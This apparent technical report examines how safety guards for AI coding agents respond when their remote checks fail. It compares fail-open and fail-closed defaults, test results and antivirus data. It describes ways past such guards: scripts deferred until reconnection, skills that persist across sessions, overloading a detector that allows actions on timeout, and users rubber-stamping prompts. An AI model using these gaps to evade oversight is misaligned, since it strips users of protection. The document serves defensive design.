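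**Scripts that run after reconnection** can carry out actions that a total outage had blocked. While offline, the agent can write a script that will later open a link or install a package. The guard can inspect the script as the agent writes it, but cannot look up the link or package while offline. When the connection returns, the script may run without a new tool call. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that guards which check tool calls do not check what background processes and scheduled jobs do later.

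One of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected uses a similar delay. It changes the agent's settings so that every new session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never opens the skill again. In the invented example's worst case, all 50 links and packages would be in scripts that run after the outage. Local rules would miss 46 of them, and the total would be 48.5, as in the partial outage.

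## Detection measured with and without the network

The miss rates in the invented example were assumptions. Two groups of tests measured actual rates, though for different remote checks. Yang ran AgentTrust with and without a remote model judge. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, had antivirus products scan malware offline and then online.

### How Yang tested AgentTrust

AgentTrust first rewrites a command to undo nine common kinds of disguise. It then compares every version with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and keeps the strictest result. Of its four verdicts, "allow" and "warn" let the action run, "review" (which corresponds to "ask") holds it for a person, and "block" (which corresponds to "deny") stops it.

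The smaller of Yang's two test sets has 300 actions, 50 in each of six categories: file operations, network access, running code, exposing credentials, sending out data and changing system settings. The correct verdict is "allow" for 133 of them, "warn" for 38 and "block" for 129. Many harmless actions closely resemble a dangerous one, so a guard can't do well by looking for a single word. For example, deleting a project's `node_modules` folder is harmless because the developer can download its packages again, but running the same command on the whole disk would be disastrous.

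Yang labelled the actions with a written rubric. An action that cannot be undone is at least high risk. The risk level also rises if the action reaches beyond the project's folder or involves credentials. Low risk means "allow", medium means "warn" and high means "block". Sending a credential off the machine always means "block".

The larger set has 630 actions and covers more cloud services, package managers and programming languages. Of these actions, 188 are labeled "allow", 98 "warn" and 344 "block", and about 95 are disguised commands.

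In both sets, a false negative is an action labelled "block" that the guard allowed or only warned about. A false positive is an action labelled "allow" that received any other verdict, including a warning.

### Results with and without the judge

Yang compared five guards. The first is a list of 50 regular expressions for well-known dangerous commands. The second is AgentTrust with only its local rules. The third adds a remote judge that assesses every action the rules do not block, and the guard takes the stricter of the two verdicts. The fourth is the same judge without any rules. The fifth is NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that Yang set up to prompt the judge's model to assess whether each action was safe.

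| Guard | Missed, 300 set | False positives, 300 set | Missed, 630 set | False positives, 630 set | Median time, 300 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with remote judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 1,461 ms |
| Remote judge only | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1,345 ms |
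| NeMo Guardrails | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 3,558 ms |

The 50 patterns caught only 15 of the 129 dangerous actions in the smaller set. They flagged no harmless actions, but a guard that never flags anything would have the same false-positive rate. NeMo Guardrails caught every dangerous action because it flagged almost everything, including routine commands. Yang points out that its designers built this kind of check for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

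AgentTrust's rules missed 7 of the 129 dangerous actions and flagged 3 of the 133 harmless ones. With the judge, it missed 1 and flagged 12. These counts are small, so 7 misses in 129 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 11%, and 1 in 129 with a rate of up to about 4%. The larger set gives firmer evidence that the judge reduces misses, which fell from 22 to 1 of 344.

On its own, the judge missed 3 dangerous actions in the smaller set and 6 in the larger one, fewer than the rules did. The rules were far faster and raised fewer false alarms, but Yang's description of them as an improvement over the judge on every measure is wrong about misses.

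Yang intended to test a sixth guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, but could not reach its hosting company from mainland China without a proxy. A remote check can therefore be unavailable to some users even when nothing has broken.

### What the judge changes

Adding the judge reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 88.0% on the smaller set and from 95.4% to 90.5% on the larger one. Yang attributes this to harmless actions outnumbering dangerous ones, so that the extra false positives outweigh the misses prevented. But the smaller set has almost equal numbers of actions labeled harmless and dangerous, and the larger set has nearly twice as many labeled dangerous as harmless.

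The published rates suggest another cause. On the larger set, AgentTrust with the judge gave about 60 wrong verdicts, of which 1 was a missed dangerous action and 9 were false positives. The other 50 or so must be actions labelled "warn" that received a different verdict, or actions labelled "block" that went to a person for review. Since the judge can only make a verdict stricter, many of these were probably "warn" actions that it stopped. Users would experience them as extra interruptions, but the false positive rate does not include them.

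The judge tended to be strict about routine commands that depend on context, such as copying files to a test server. It had no information about the project's policies or which servers mattered. Yang suggests adding these details to the judge's instructions.

The effect of losing the judge depends on its role. CARE uses its judge to clear commands that the rules have flagged, so losing it mainly caused extra interruptions in CARE's main test. In Yang's test, the judge checks for dangers that the rules did not block, so without it more dangerous actions would get through, including 21 more on the larger set. This assumes that the guard falls back on its rules, but AgentTrust returns "review" if the user has enabled the judge and it cannot be reached.

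AgentTrust can store the judge's earlier verdicts, but it can reuse one only for an identical request. In a simulation of 5,000 requests from long coding sessions, Yang gave each request new content, so none matched an earlier one and AgentTrust needed the network every time. The simulation was meant to measure cost, and the cache still cut the estimated amount of text sent to the judge by 87%.

The delay is a bigger obstacle in everyday use than it appears from the table. On the larger set, the median time with the judge was only 8.6 ms, because the rules blocked about half of the actions without calling it. Actions sent to the judge took about 1.6 seconds on average. A real agent's actions are mostly harmless, so the rules would block few of them and the agent would wait for the judge almost every time.

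Yang also tried consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". In a pilot on the smaller set, this kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% as many false positives. That would mean roughly five fewer misses and three more false positives, instead of six and nine. It would also reduce waiting, since most actions would be checked only on the machine.

### How much the local parts contribute

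Yang switched off parts of AgentTrust one at a time to measure what each contributes. Without normalisation, the step that undoes disguises in commands, AgentTrust missed 54 dangerous actions in the larger set instead of 22 (15.7% rather than 6.4%). This local step therefore prevented 32 misses, while the remote judge prevented 21. Disguised commands make up about 15% of that set, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Normalisation made no difference on the smaller set, which contains few of them.

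Keeping a session history took most of the rules' running time. Without it, the median fell from 1.77 ms to 0.22 ms on the smaller set. Both times are negligible next to a remote query, so designers have little reason to leave out local checks for speed.

Adding rules greatly improved accuracy at first. An early version with 22 rules gave the correct verdict for 44.3% of the 300 actions, and a version with 68 rules did so for 94.0%. A later version with 86 rules reached 97.7%, and increasing the number to 170 brought no further gain on this set. The later versions also used four special rules, discussed below. The newest rules may still help with actions outside the 300.

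### Why real miss rates are probably higher

Yang used the 300 actions to develop the rules, so a high score partly shows that the rules fit the test. To correct for this, Yang wrote the larger set after freezing an earlier version of the rules, but then added rules for the dangerous actions that version had missed and kept those actions in the test. Yang discloses this and does not claim that the larger set measures performance on unseen actions. For comparison, CARE's rules missed about 24% of dangerous commands in a test built largely from other people's attack collections.

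The labels are a second weakness because Yang assigned them alone. Yang recommends that a second person label a sample but reports no such check. The same person also wrote the rules and the rubric, so the two are likely to agree on doubtful cases more often than if two people working independently had written them. A different labeller might consider some of the judge's stricter verdicts correct.

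The paper also reports AgentTrust's accuracy on the larger set inconsistently, as 96.7% in the summary and 95.4% in the comparison with other guards. It does not explain the difference, which is about eight actions.

The judge's results may understate what a current model can do. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and a newer model might raise fewer false alarms. It would still need a network connection unless it ran on the user's machine.

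Finally, dangerous actions are much more common in the tests than in normal work. They make up 43% of the smaller set and 55% of the larger one. This strongly affects whether the judge is worth having. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, then:

false positives added per miss prevented = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (increase in false positive rate / decrease in miss rate)

If 1 in 100 actions is dangerous, the rates from the smaller set give 99 × 6.7 / 4.6, or about 144 extra false positives for each dangerous action stopped. The rates from the larger set give 99 × 2.7 / 6.1, or about 44. That could be worthwhile for an agent with access to a production database, but the user of an agent editing a hobby project would probably start approving everything without reading it.

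### Four rules that act as a threat list

AgentTrust does not look up reputations, but a threat list might help it judge some of the 300 test actions, which involve fictional malicious websites with names such as `evil.com`. Four optional rules list these names. Yang leaves those rules out of the normal set and notes that real deployments would use outside threat data instead.

With the four rules, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.0%, or six more correct verdicts out of 300. The list contained every bad name in the test because its author knew them all in advance, which a real service would not. The best of four services in the *ReDence* study initially covered about 20% of new scam sites. At that rate, a list would have corrected only about one of the six verdicts.

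On the other hand, 84 of the 129 dangerous actions fall outside the network access and sending out data categories, so a list of bad websites would probably be irrelevant to most of them. Such a list would matter more for an agent that mostly opens links. The two-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of what a lookup contributes, and measuring real lookups requires a different test.

### Antivirus products offline and online

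Antivirus products have combined local and remote checks for years. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. Each product scanned the files without an internet connection and then with one. If no scan detected a file, the testers ran it with the internet available to see whether the product would stop it or undo its changes.

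The test therefore gives three rates for each product: offline detection, online detection, and online protection after running the files. The table shows the two detection rates for five of the products. It includes Norton because Norton's owner, Gen Digital, also makes Sage.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Missed offline, of 10,000 | Missed online, of 10,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
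| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 240 | 240 | 4 |
| Norton | 96.3% | 98.7% | 370 | 130 | 9 |
| Microsoft Defender | 89.2% | 98.1% | 1,080 | 190 | 3 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 1,390 | 80 | 14 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 4,390 | 1,180 | 54 |

Losing the connection made no difference to Bitdefender's scans, but McAfee missed about 17 times as many files offline as it did online. McAfee had the highest online detection rate of all 20 products and the fifth-lowest offline rate. A product's online results are therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform in an outage.

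Across all 20 products, the median detection rate was only slightly lower offline (96.3%) than online (97.8%). The average differed more, at 91.2% offline and 96.8% online, because a few products did very badly without a connection.

The medians also include some engines more than once. G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine; F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use Avira's; and AVG and Norton use Avast's. All of these do well offline. Counting each engine once leaves 13 results, with medians of 92.1% offline and 97.6% online. The typical engine therefore missed about three times as many files offline as online.

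The gap would probably be wider for newer malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files in early February and updated the products in early March, so vendors had about a month to add the threats to their local data. A file that appeared today would be missing from the local data, and only the online service could already have a record of it.

The laboratory also removed some files that every product had detected, starting with the oldest. This slightly lowers all the rates and makes the products easier to tell apart.

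Running the files with a connection closed most of the remaining gap. Protection rates averaged 99.79%, and even Panda reached 99.17%. But AV-Comparatives did not run the files offline, so the test does not show how well the products protect a disconnected computer overall. Some products can recognise malware by its behaviour, and part of that ability may work locally, so the offline detection rates could understate their protection.

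### Why offline scans can raise more false alarms

An outage can cause false alarms as well as missed threats, because remote services also keep records of harmless files, which products use to cancel false alarms. Suppose that local heuristics flag 30 harmless files and the remote service recognises 25 of them as well-known programs. The user gets 5 false alarms online and 30 offline.

AV-Comparatives gives this as a reason false alarms can be more frequent offline. It adds that some local scanners may use more aggressive heuristics without a connection, so a few products may detect a threat offline that they miss online. The published false alarm counts do not separate online from offline results, so the test does not show how much being offline affects them.

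Whether an agent guard has this problem depends on how it combines its results. If it takes the strictest verdict, as in the first section, a good reputation record can never cancel a warning, so the guard produces these false positives with or without the network, and an outage adds none. If a good record can cancel a warning, the user gets fewer interruptions online and more during an outage.

If the registry is unreachable, the guard can't confirm that `preact` is an established package and not an imitation of `react`. For packages that aren't on a local list, it must then either flag every similar name or ignore the resemblance.

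AV-Comparatives recommends that products which depend heavily on the cloud warn users when the cloud is unreachable. It also reminds users that the vendor's service can be unreachable even when their internet connection works. Users may not notice this partial outage, described earlier, because everything else still works.

### Products for machines that are never connected

Some computers, such as those that control factories and power plants, have no internet connection by design. In January 2026, AV-Comparatives tested whether security products could protect them (*Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026*, 2026). In the test scenario, an attacker who already has access to the machine tries to run malicious code from a USB drive.

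In three of the five attacks, a malicious program imitated a legitimate one. The first had no valid signature, the second had an invalid certificate, and the third had a valid certificate that had leaked. In the fourth attack, a trusted program loaded a malicious component, and in the fifth, the attacker had altered a trusted program. Each product also had to let a legitimate update run, so a product that blocked everything would fail.

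Two products passed, Kaspersky Industrial CyberSecurity for Nodes and Trellix Endpoint Security. Both stopped all five attacks and allowed the update. The laboratory's report on the Kaspersky product is *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026), and its report on the Trellix product has the same title.

Kaspersky's product, with its cloud service switched off, stopped the attacks mainly with heuristics and an allowlist of programs. To build the allowlist, the testers had the product generate rules for the software already on the machine. They then ran it in a mode that only reports what it would block, and switched on blocking after checking the results.

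Trellix's settings were similarly strict. AV-Comparatives lists "Unknown" and "Might Be Trusted" among the thresholds at which the product took action, so a file could trigger a response without having a bad record. The product also blocked the creation of files ending in `.exe`, the usual ending for Windows programs.

These results show that a product can stop unfamiliar attacks without any remote data, but five attacks are too few to show reliably how often. A product with a 55% chance of stopping each attack would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all five. Vendors also chose their own settings, and the pass rate is unknown because AV-Comparatives does not publish reports on products that fail.

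The laboratory runs a similar certification for connected machines, and no product that entered it in 2026 passed. This does not mean that a connection makes products worse, because the entrants may have been different and the connected test uses Windows 11 instead of Windows 10.

The harder problem for a coding agent is that its machine changes constantly. A factory computer may run the same programs for years, so its allowlist rarely needs updating, but a coding agent writes scripts, builds programs and installs packages every day. Under Trellix's test settings, it could not compile a Windows program. Strict allowlists are more practical for the parts of an agent's work that stay the same, such as the test command it runs and the servers it contacts.

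### From files to agent actions

The antivirus results apply most directly to malicious packages and plugins, because these consist of files. If an agent installs a package containing known malware, the user's antivirus product may catch it even if the guard doesn't. The product's offline detection rate matters most in a partial outage, when the agent can still download new files but the antivirus service is unreachable.

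Even for packages, the rates probably overstate detection. The laboratory chose malware that was common among ordinary users, while the threats to agents are often scripts or written instructions. Fewer than half the engines flagged each of VirusTotal's four examples, whereas the products in the malware test detected an average of 96.8% of the files when online.

Agent guards also store much less threat data locally. Bitdefender's scanner did equally well offline, presumably because it already had the data and methods it needed on the machine. A guard with a few hundred rules for commands has nothing comparable for packages. In the invented example, lookups and rules together caught about 16 of 20 malicious packages and the rules alone caught 1, a much larger drop than any product in the malware test had.

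The malware test offers almost no guidance on links. Its files were at least about four weeks old when the products scanned them, whereas half of reported phishing pages disappear within about five and a half hours. AV-Comparatives tests protection against live web addresses separately, and such a test can work only with a connection to those addresses.

For commands, which a reputation lookup cannot assess, Yang's test is the better evidence, and there the local rules did most of the work.

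The two kinds of test also differ in how they count questions to the user. In AV-Comparatives' malware test, a product gets half credit if it asks the user and the wrong answer would let the malware change the system, though this did not happen in March 2026. Yang does not count "review" as a miss, which assumes that the reviewer will stop the action. The half credit is arbitrary, but it accounts for people sometimes approving things they should not. A guard that asks more questions during an outage would look better under Yang's method than under AV-Comparatives'.

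Neither test measures an agent guard whose reputation lookups have stopped working. A tester could run one guard on the same set of actions three times: with every service available, with only the reputation service blocked, and with no network. The set would need links and packages of known age, because local data is more likely to include old threats. Most of the actions would need to be harmless, so that the false positives were realistic. Reporting allowed, questioned and denied actions separately for commands, links and packages would show which protection the guard had lost and how many extra questions it asked to compensate.

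## What existing guards do when a remote check fails

A remote check can fail because the service refuses the connection, answers too late, returns an error or sends a reply that the guard cannot read. Guards handle these failures differently, and Claude Code handles failures in two of its own checks in opposite ways. Most of the evidence is vendors' documentation, which describes intended behaviour. To find out what an installed version does, a user would have to test it with the service blocked.

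### Failed lookups and internal errors in Sage

Sage handles a failed lookup differently from an error in its own code. If its reputation services are unreachable, it continues with its local rules, according to an Avast support page updated on 28 May 2026. Sage should therefore still deny the deletion of the home directory (action A). But its address and package checks stop, so the phishing page (B) and the lookalike package (C) would pass unless a local rule matched them.

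Gen Digital promises on its page for version 0.15.0 of the OpenClaw plugin that an error inside Sage will never block the agent, so the action proceeds. An internal error could therefore let through even a command to delete the home directory. Allowing an action after a failed lookup is also failing open, but it removes only one layer of protection, while an internal error can remove all of them.

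If the reputation service alone were down, Sage could still get the lookalike package's age from the public registry, but Avast does not explain whether it would.

Neither company gives a time limit for lookups or mentions an alert when Sage falls back on its local rules, so users may not notice a partial outage.

### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Microsoft Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, lets organisations connect an outside threat detector, a web service that approves or blocks each tool call. When Microsoft launched this feature in September 2025, the detector had one second to respond. If it missed that limit, the agent treated the call as approved. Microsoft's undated instructions for developers of such detectors give the same time limit and default.

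The current instructions for administrators, also undated, add a setting called "Set error behavior", which covers both late answers and errors. By default the agent continues, but an administrator can choose to block the query instead. However, the same page still has a note that the tool proceeds if no decision arrives within a second. The note may describe only the default, or Microsoft may not have updated it. An administrator who chooses to block should test the setting with a detector set up to answer late.

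One second is short for a remote model judge. In Yang's test of AgentTrust, the median check with a remote judge took 1.46 seconds, so more than half of those verdicts would have arrived too late. By default, Copilot Studio would have treated every late verdict as an approval, including correct decisions to block. CARE's judge was fast enough, but it ran on the researchers' own powerful server.

A detector could pass the connection test during setup and still be too slow in use, because the test sends an empty request, while a real request contains the user's prompt, recent messages, the results of earlier tool calls and the proposed inputs. Copilot Studio logs every interaction with the detector, so administrators can check the logs for late answers.

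If a guard allows actions when the detector doesn't respond, an attacker can also get past it by overloading the detector instead of deceiving it. Browsers had the same weakness when they accepted certificates whose revocation check could not be completed.

### Hooks in Claude Code

Anthropic's documentation, which is undated but refers to recent version numbers, details what happens when a hook in Claude Code fails. A hook can run a local script, send the tool call to a web service, or call a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

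| What happens to a hook that runs before a tool call | Default result |
|---|---|
| The hook returns a valid decision to deny | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script crashes or does not exist | The call continues |
| The web service is unreachable or returns an error code | The call continues |
| The web service reports success but replies in plain text | The call continues |
| The MCP server is disconnected or its tool reports an error | The call continues |
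| The hook reaches its time limit | Claude Code discards any output and the call continues |

These defaults can surprise people who write guards. Claude Code reserves exit code 2 for blocking, so a script that exits with code 1, the usual signal for failure, does not block anything. To deny a call, a web service has to report success and put the denial in the body of its reply, so a "403 Forbidden" response does not deny it.

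A call that continues still goes through Claude Code's normal permission checks, so the remaining protection depends on the user's settings. In Manual mode, Claude Code may still ask the user. In bypass mode, it skips nearly all prompts, although explicit rules against an action still apply. About 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In those sessions, there may be little else to stop a dangerous action if a hook fails.

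These hooks time out after 600 seconds by default, or 30 seconds if they check the user's prompts. If a web service accepts a connection but never replies, the agent can wait ten minutes and then continue without the check. A refused connection fails much faster. Anyone who writes a hook can set a shorter limit.

From version 2.1.295, users can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook that runs a script or contacts a web service. Crashes, timeouts, error codes and unreadable replies then block the tool call, and the error message gives the reason. Anthropic does not offer this setting for hooks that call an MCP tool, so a guard that needs to fail closed should use a script or a web service.

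The setting also works only for failures that Claude Code can detect. If a guard script's reputation lookup times out but the script continues with its local rules and finishes normally, Claude Code records a success and `onFailure` has no effect. To stop the action, the guard itself has to treat the missing lookup as a reason to deny or ask.

On Windows, the result can also depend on Git Bash, a program that runs scripts written for the Bash shell. Without it, some script hooks block the call when they fail, even if `onFailure` is not set. If the user later installs Git Bash, the same hooks let the call continue when they fail. Setting `onFailure` prevents an unrelated installation from weakening the guard.

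Anthropic chose the opposite default for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code. A developer can write a hook as a function inside the program, and Claude Code blocks the tool call if that function takes too long. Anthropic applies an equivalent rule to prompts because, it says, such a function "can be acting as a policy gate that must not fail open".

A script hook can be a policy gate too, so this reason does not fully explain why scripts fail open. It is probably partly because people also use script hooks for routine jobs such as formatting code, and a broken formatter should not stop all work.

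### When a model judge gives no verdict

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of most permission prompts. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026.

On many connections, Anthropic's server reviews actions in the same requests that produce the agent's next steps. If the server does not offer reviews for a session, Claude Code sends separate requests to the classifier. If the server should have reviewed an action but the result is missing or unreadable, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, according to Anthropic.

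Combining the review with the model's own requests probably makes failing closed less disruptive. If the connection to the server breaks, the agent usually stops too, so it is less often able to act while the check is down. Sage's reputation service, by contrast, can fail while the agent works normally.

Denying unreviewed actions also leaves many ordinary tasks unaffected, because they never reach the classifier. Claude Code can still read files and edit most files in the project folder. It can also run the project's tests (action E) if the user has a narrow rule allowing the test command.

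A recognised command to delete the home directory (A) also skips the classifier by default, but Claude Code never approves it automatically in auto mode. Installing the lookalike package (C) or uploading credentials (D) with a shell command would normally need a review, so Claude Code would deny both during an outage.

The user sees a message such as "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety", which Anthropic lists among Claude Code's errors. Users can normally approve a blocked action for another attempt from the list of recent blocks, but Claude Code leaves some of these actions off that list.

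Anthropic notes that the check can fail without an outage if a company's account with Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, lacks access to the classifier's model. Waiting would not fix that, so a good error message should distinguish it from a temporary failure. For temporary failures, Claude Code retries many kinds of request up to ten times, waiting longer each time, before it shows an error.

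Auto mode is less strict about work that is already done. When a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) finishes a task, the classifier reviews the subagent's work and final report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work. This is reasonable because withholding the report could not undo the subagent's actions, and Claude Code has already checked those actions one by one.

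AgentTrust (Yang, May 2026) returns "review", its equivalent of "ask", when it cannot get a usable reply from its judge because of a missing access key, a network timeout, a service error or an unreadable response. It also returns "review" after an error in its own code, where Sage would allow the action.

It also gives these results a confidence of 0.3. Completed checks score at least 0.6, so software that reads the results can recognise a failed check. Yang wrote 13 automated tests for AgentTrust's safety guarantees. Three cover a missing judge and two cover internal errors. The three judge tests check for missing keys and a clear explanation, but none simulates a network timeout.

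How often an outage would interrupt the user depends on when AgentTrust consults the judge. In its published procedure, AgentTrust consults the judge only if the rules return "warn" or "review", so an outage would mainly turn some warnings into questions for the user. In Yang's main experiment, the judge assessed every action that the rules did not block. If the judge had been unreachable in that experiment, all 133 harmless actions in the smaller test set would have counted as false positives.

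AgentTrust's published procedure allows a phishing link by default if it matches no rule. It does not consult the judge in that case, so no check can fail and trigger a review.

*Prisma AIRS Plugin*, an undated guide to an OpenClaw plugin, describes the plugin as failing closed by default. The plugin sends messages and tool calls to a scanning service run by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only five of the plugin's 12 hooks can block. The other seven keep logs, remove private data or add warnings, so failing closed can have little effect on them.

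Two of the five blocking hooks run before tool calls, and the other three scan messages. If all five fail closed, an outage of the scanning service could stop the whole conversation, not just unreviewed actions. Users can switch off each hook separately. They can also let the model decide when to use some features, but then the model might never start a scan, and the plugin would have no failure to respond to.

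### Reporting that a check did not run

The agent-guards toolkit gives no verdict if it cannot complete a check. When the user switches off its network access, its online tools report that they could not check. Its developer adopted this rule after four services in an earlier version returned answers such as "safe" or "no known vulnerabilities" when the lookup had failed or never started, according to Socket's copy of the project's description. The developer now considers a tool that gives a false all-clear worse than no tool.

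This is the separate "unknown" result that a guard needs during an outage, but it does not block anything on its own. The agent calls these tools itself, so it could see that a package check had failed and install the package anyway.

The toolkit also discards any rule update with an invalid signature and keeps its existing rules. Each result includes the version of the rules used, so users can tell whether those rules are out of date.

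Anthropic's security guidance plugin for Claude Code makes skipped checks less visible. It reviews the code Claude writes, using a local pattern check after each edit and a separate model for deeper reviews. According to Anthropic, if the session cannot sign in to a model service, the plugin skips the model reviews and runs only the pattern check. It records diagnostics in a log file that many users will never open.

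None of the plugin's checks can block an edit, so skipping a review does not let through anything the plugin would have stopped. But a user could mistake the absence of warnings for a clean review. The same mistake is possible with local checks, because the plugin ignores custom rules in a YAML file if the software needed to read YAML is not installed.

### The vendors' reasons

Vendors that fail open mainly want to avoid interrupting work. Gen Digital does not want its own errors to stop the agent, and Microsoft says its feature adds control while preserving "a smooth user experience". Avoiding interruptions also has some security benefit, because many users would uninstall a guard that stopped every agent whenever its service went down, and they would then lose the local rules too.

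The argument is stronger for brief, accidental failures than for long ones, and stronger for actions that users can undo. It does not justify hiding the failure, since a short notice would barely interrupt anyone.

Yang argues for the opposite default, that a guard should assume the worst when it cannot finish its check, because an action's effects may be irreversible. Anthropic has a similar reason for denying actions in auto mode when its classifier fails. The classifier has replaced the user's approval, so if it failed open, actions would often run without any review. Sage usually adds to the host's own permission checks, which may still catch something after Sage fails, so failing open is more defensible for Sage unless the user has turned those checks off.

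Anthropic's own data suggest that asking the user protects less than one might hope. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

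Anthropic published these results to support its new default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The prompts also gave no special warning. Users might pay more attention to a guard that prompted them only during an outage and explained that it could not check a link. Users also reject some requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to keep such prompts rare.

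If users rejected dangerous links at the same 13.6% rate, asking them would help only slightly. In the invented example, 27 malicious links got past the local rules during a partial outage, and asking users about each one would stop about 4.

### Documented behaviour compared

"Unclear" in the table means that the descriptions discussed above do not settle the point.

| Guard and date of document | Trigger | Time limit | Default | Can users change it? | Does the user get a notice? |
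|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage (May 2026) | Reputation service unreachable | Unclear | Continue with local rules | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sage plugin 0.15.0 (undated) | Internal error | Unclear | Allow | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copilot Studio at launch (2025) | No answer from detector | 1 second | Allow | Only by disconnecting the detector | Unclear, but administrators have logs |
| Copilot Studio, current instructions (undated) | Late answer or error | 1 second | Allow | Yes, administrators can choose to block | Unclear |
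| Claude Code, script or web service hook (undated) | Crash, error, lost connection or timeout | 600 seconds, or 30 for user prompts | Continue to normal permission checks | Yes, from version 2.1.295 | Yes, for errors |
| Claude Code, MCP tool hook (undated) | Server disconnected, tool error or timeout | 600 seconds, or 30 for user prompts | Continue to normal permission checks | No such setting | Yes, for errors |
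| Agent SDK function hook (undated) | Timeout | Unclear | Deny | Unclear | Yes, for user prompts |
| Claude Code auto mode (undated) | No verdict from classifier or server | Unclear | Deny | Only by switching to another mode | Yes |
| AgentTrust (May 2026) | Judge unavailable or internal error | Unclear | Ask ("review") | Unclear | Yes, in the result |
| agent-guards (undated) | Network access switched off | None | No verdict | Unclear | The tool reports it to the agent |
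| Prisma AIRS plugin (undated) | Failed scan | Unclear | Deny | Unclear, but users can switch off each hook | Unclear |

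## Choosing the response to each action during an outage

When a lookup fails, the guard may block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. It can't rule out both mistakes, so it should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

### When to stop an action

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the guard knows about it. *H* is the harm if a dangerous action runs, and *D* is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one, such as lost time. The expected costs are:

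- running the action: *p* × *H*
- stopping the action: (1 − *p*) × *D*

Stopping is cheaper when:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

This rule applies whenever one kind of error is worse than another. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a deceased donor's kidney to patients in the usual order. *PRISM* (2026) derives a version for AI assistants that offer help without being asked.

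If *D* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The guard should then stop any action with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The threshold falls as the possible harm grows:

| Harm, if a wrongful stop costs 1 | Stop the action if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose 2 in 1,000 packages of the kind an agent wants to install are malicious, so *p* is 0.002. The reputation service detects 90% of malicious packages and never flags a harmless one. Out of 100,000 such packages, 200 are malicious and the service flags 180 of them. The other 20 are among the 99,820 packages with a clean result, so a clean lookup reduces *p* to about 0.0002. This is below the threshold of 0.001, so the guard lets the package through. During an outage, *p* stays at 0.002, so the guard should hold the same package.

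For this package, the outage changes the decision only if the harm *H* is between about 500 and 5,000. Below that range, the guard could install the package without a lookup, and above it, the guard should hold the package even after a clean lookup. An action **depends on reputation** if the guard would stop it without a lookup but run it after a clean one.

Even when the service works, a clean result from a weak lookup may not justify running an action. In this example, the service has to detect at least half of the malicious packages to bring *p* below the threshold. If it detected only 20%, about the share of new scam sites that the best service in *ReDence* covered at first, a clean result would reduce *p* only to 0.0016, and the guard should hold the package with or without the network.

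These costs and probabilities are invented, and a designer would have trouble finding the real ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) sets the cost of a catastrophic miss at 50 times that of a false alarm, a ratio Turan acknowledges is a choice. He also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky. Estimates this rough don't justify calculating *p* to four decimal places for every tool call. It is more realistic to sort actions into a few groups and use the formula to choose a response for each group.

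Rare disasters need an extra safeguard, because the average loss can look acceptable even when the worst outcome isn't. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that rely on stored memories, lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a loss above a set size is below a fixed limit.

### Five possible responses

Besides the verdicts allow, ask and deny, a guard has two more options:

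- **Defer:** hold the action and check it again when the service returns.
- **Restrict:** run the action with limits, such as no access to passwords.

Even if a host accepts only the three usual verdicts, a guard can defer an action by denying it for now and keeping it on a waiting list, or restrict it by allowing a modified version. In Claude Code, a hook can rewrite a tool call's input, according to Anthropic. AgentTrust has 37 rules that suggest a safer version of a flagged command, such as one that grants narrower file permissions, but Yang did not design them to apply it.

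The table compares the five responses for the package with *p* = 0.002, *D* = 1 and *H* = 1,000. It assumes that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 100.

| Response | Expected cost | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.0 | None |
| Ask a user who rejects 13.6% of dangerous actions | 0.002 × 0.864 × 1,000 = 1.7 | The interruption, and any harmless packages the user rejects |
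| Deny | 0.998 × 1 = 1.0 | None |
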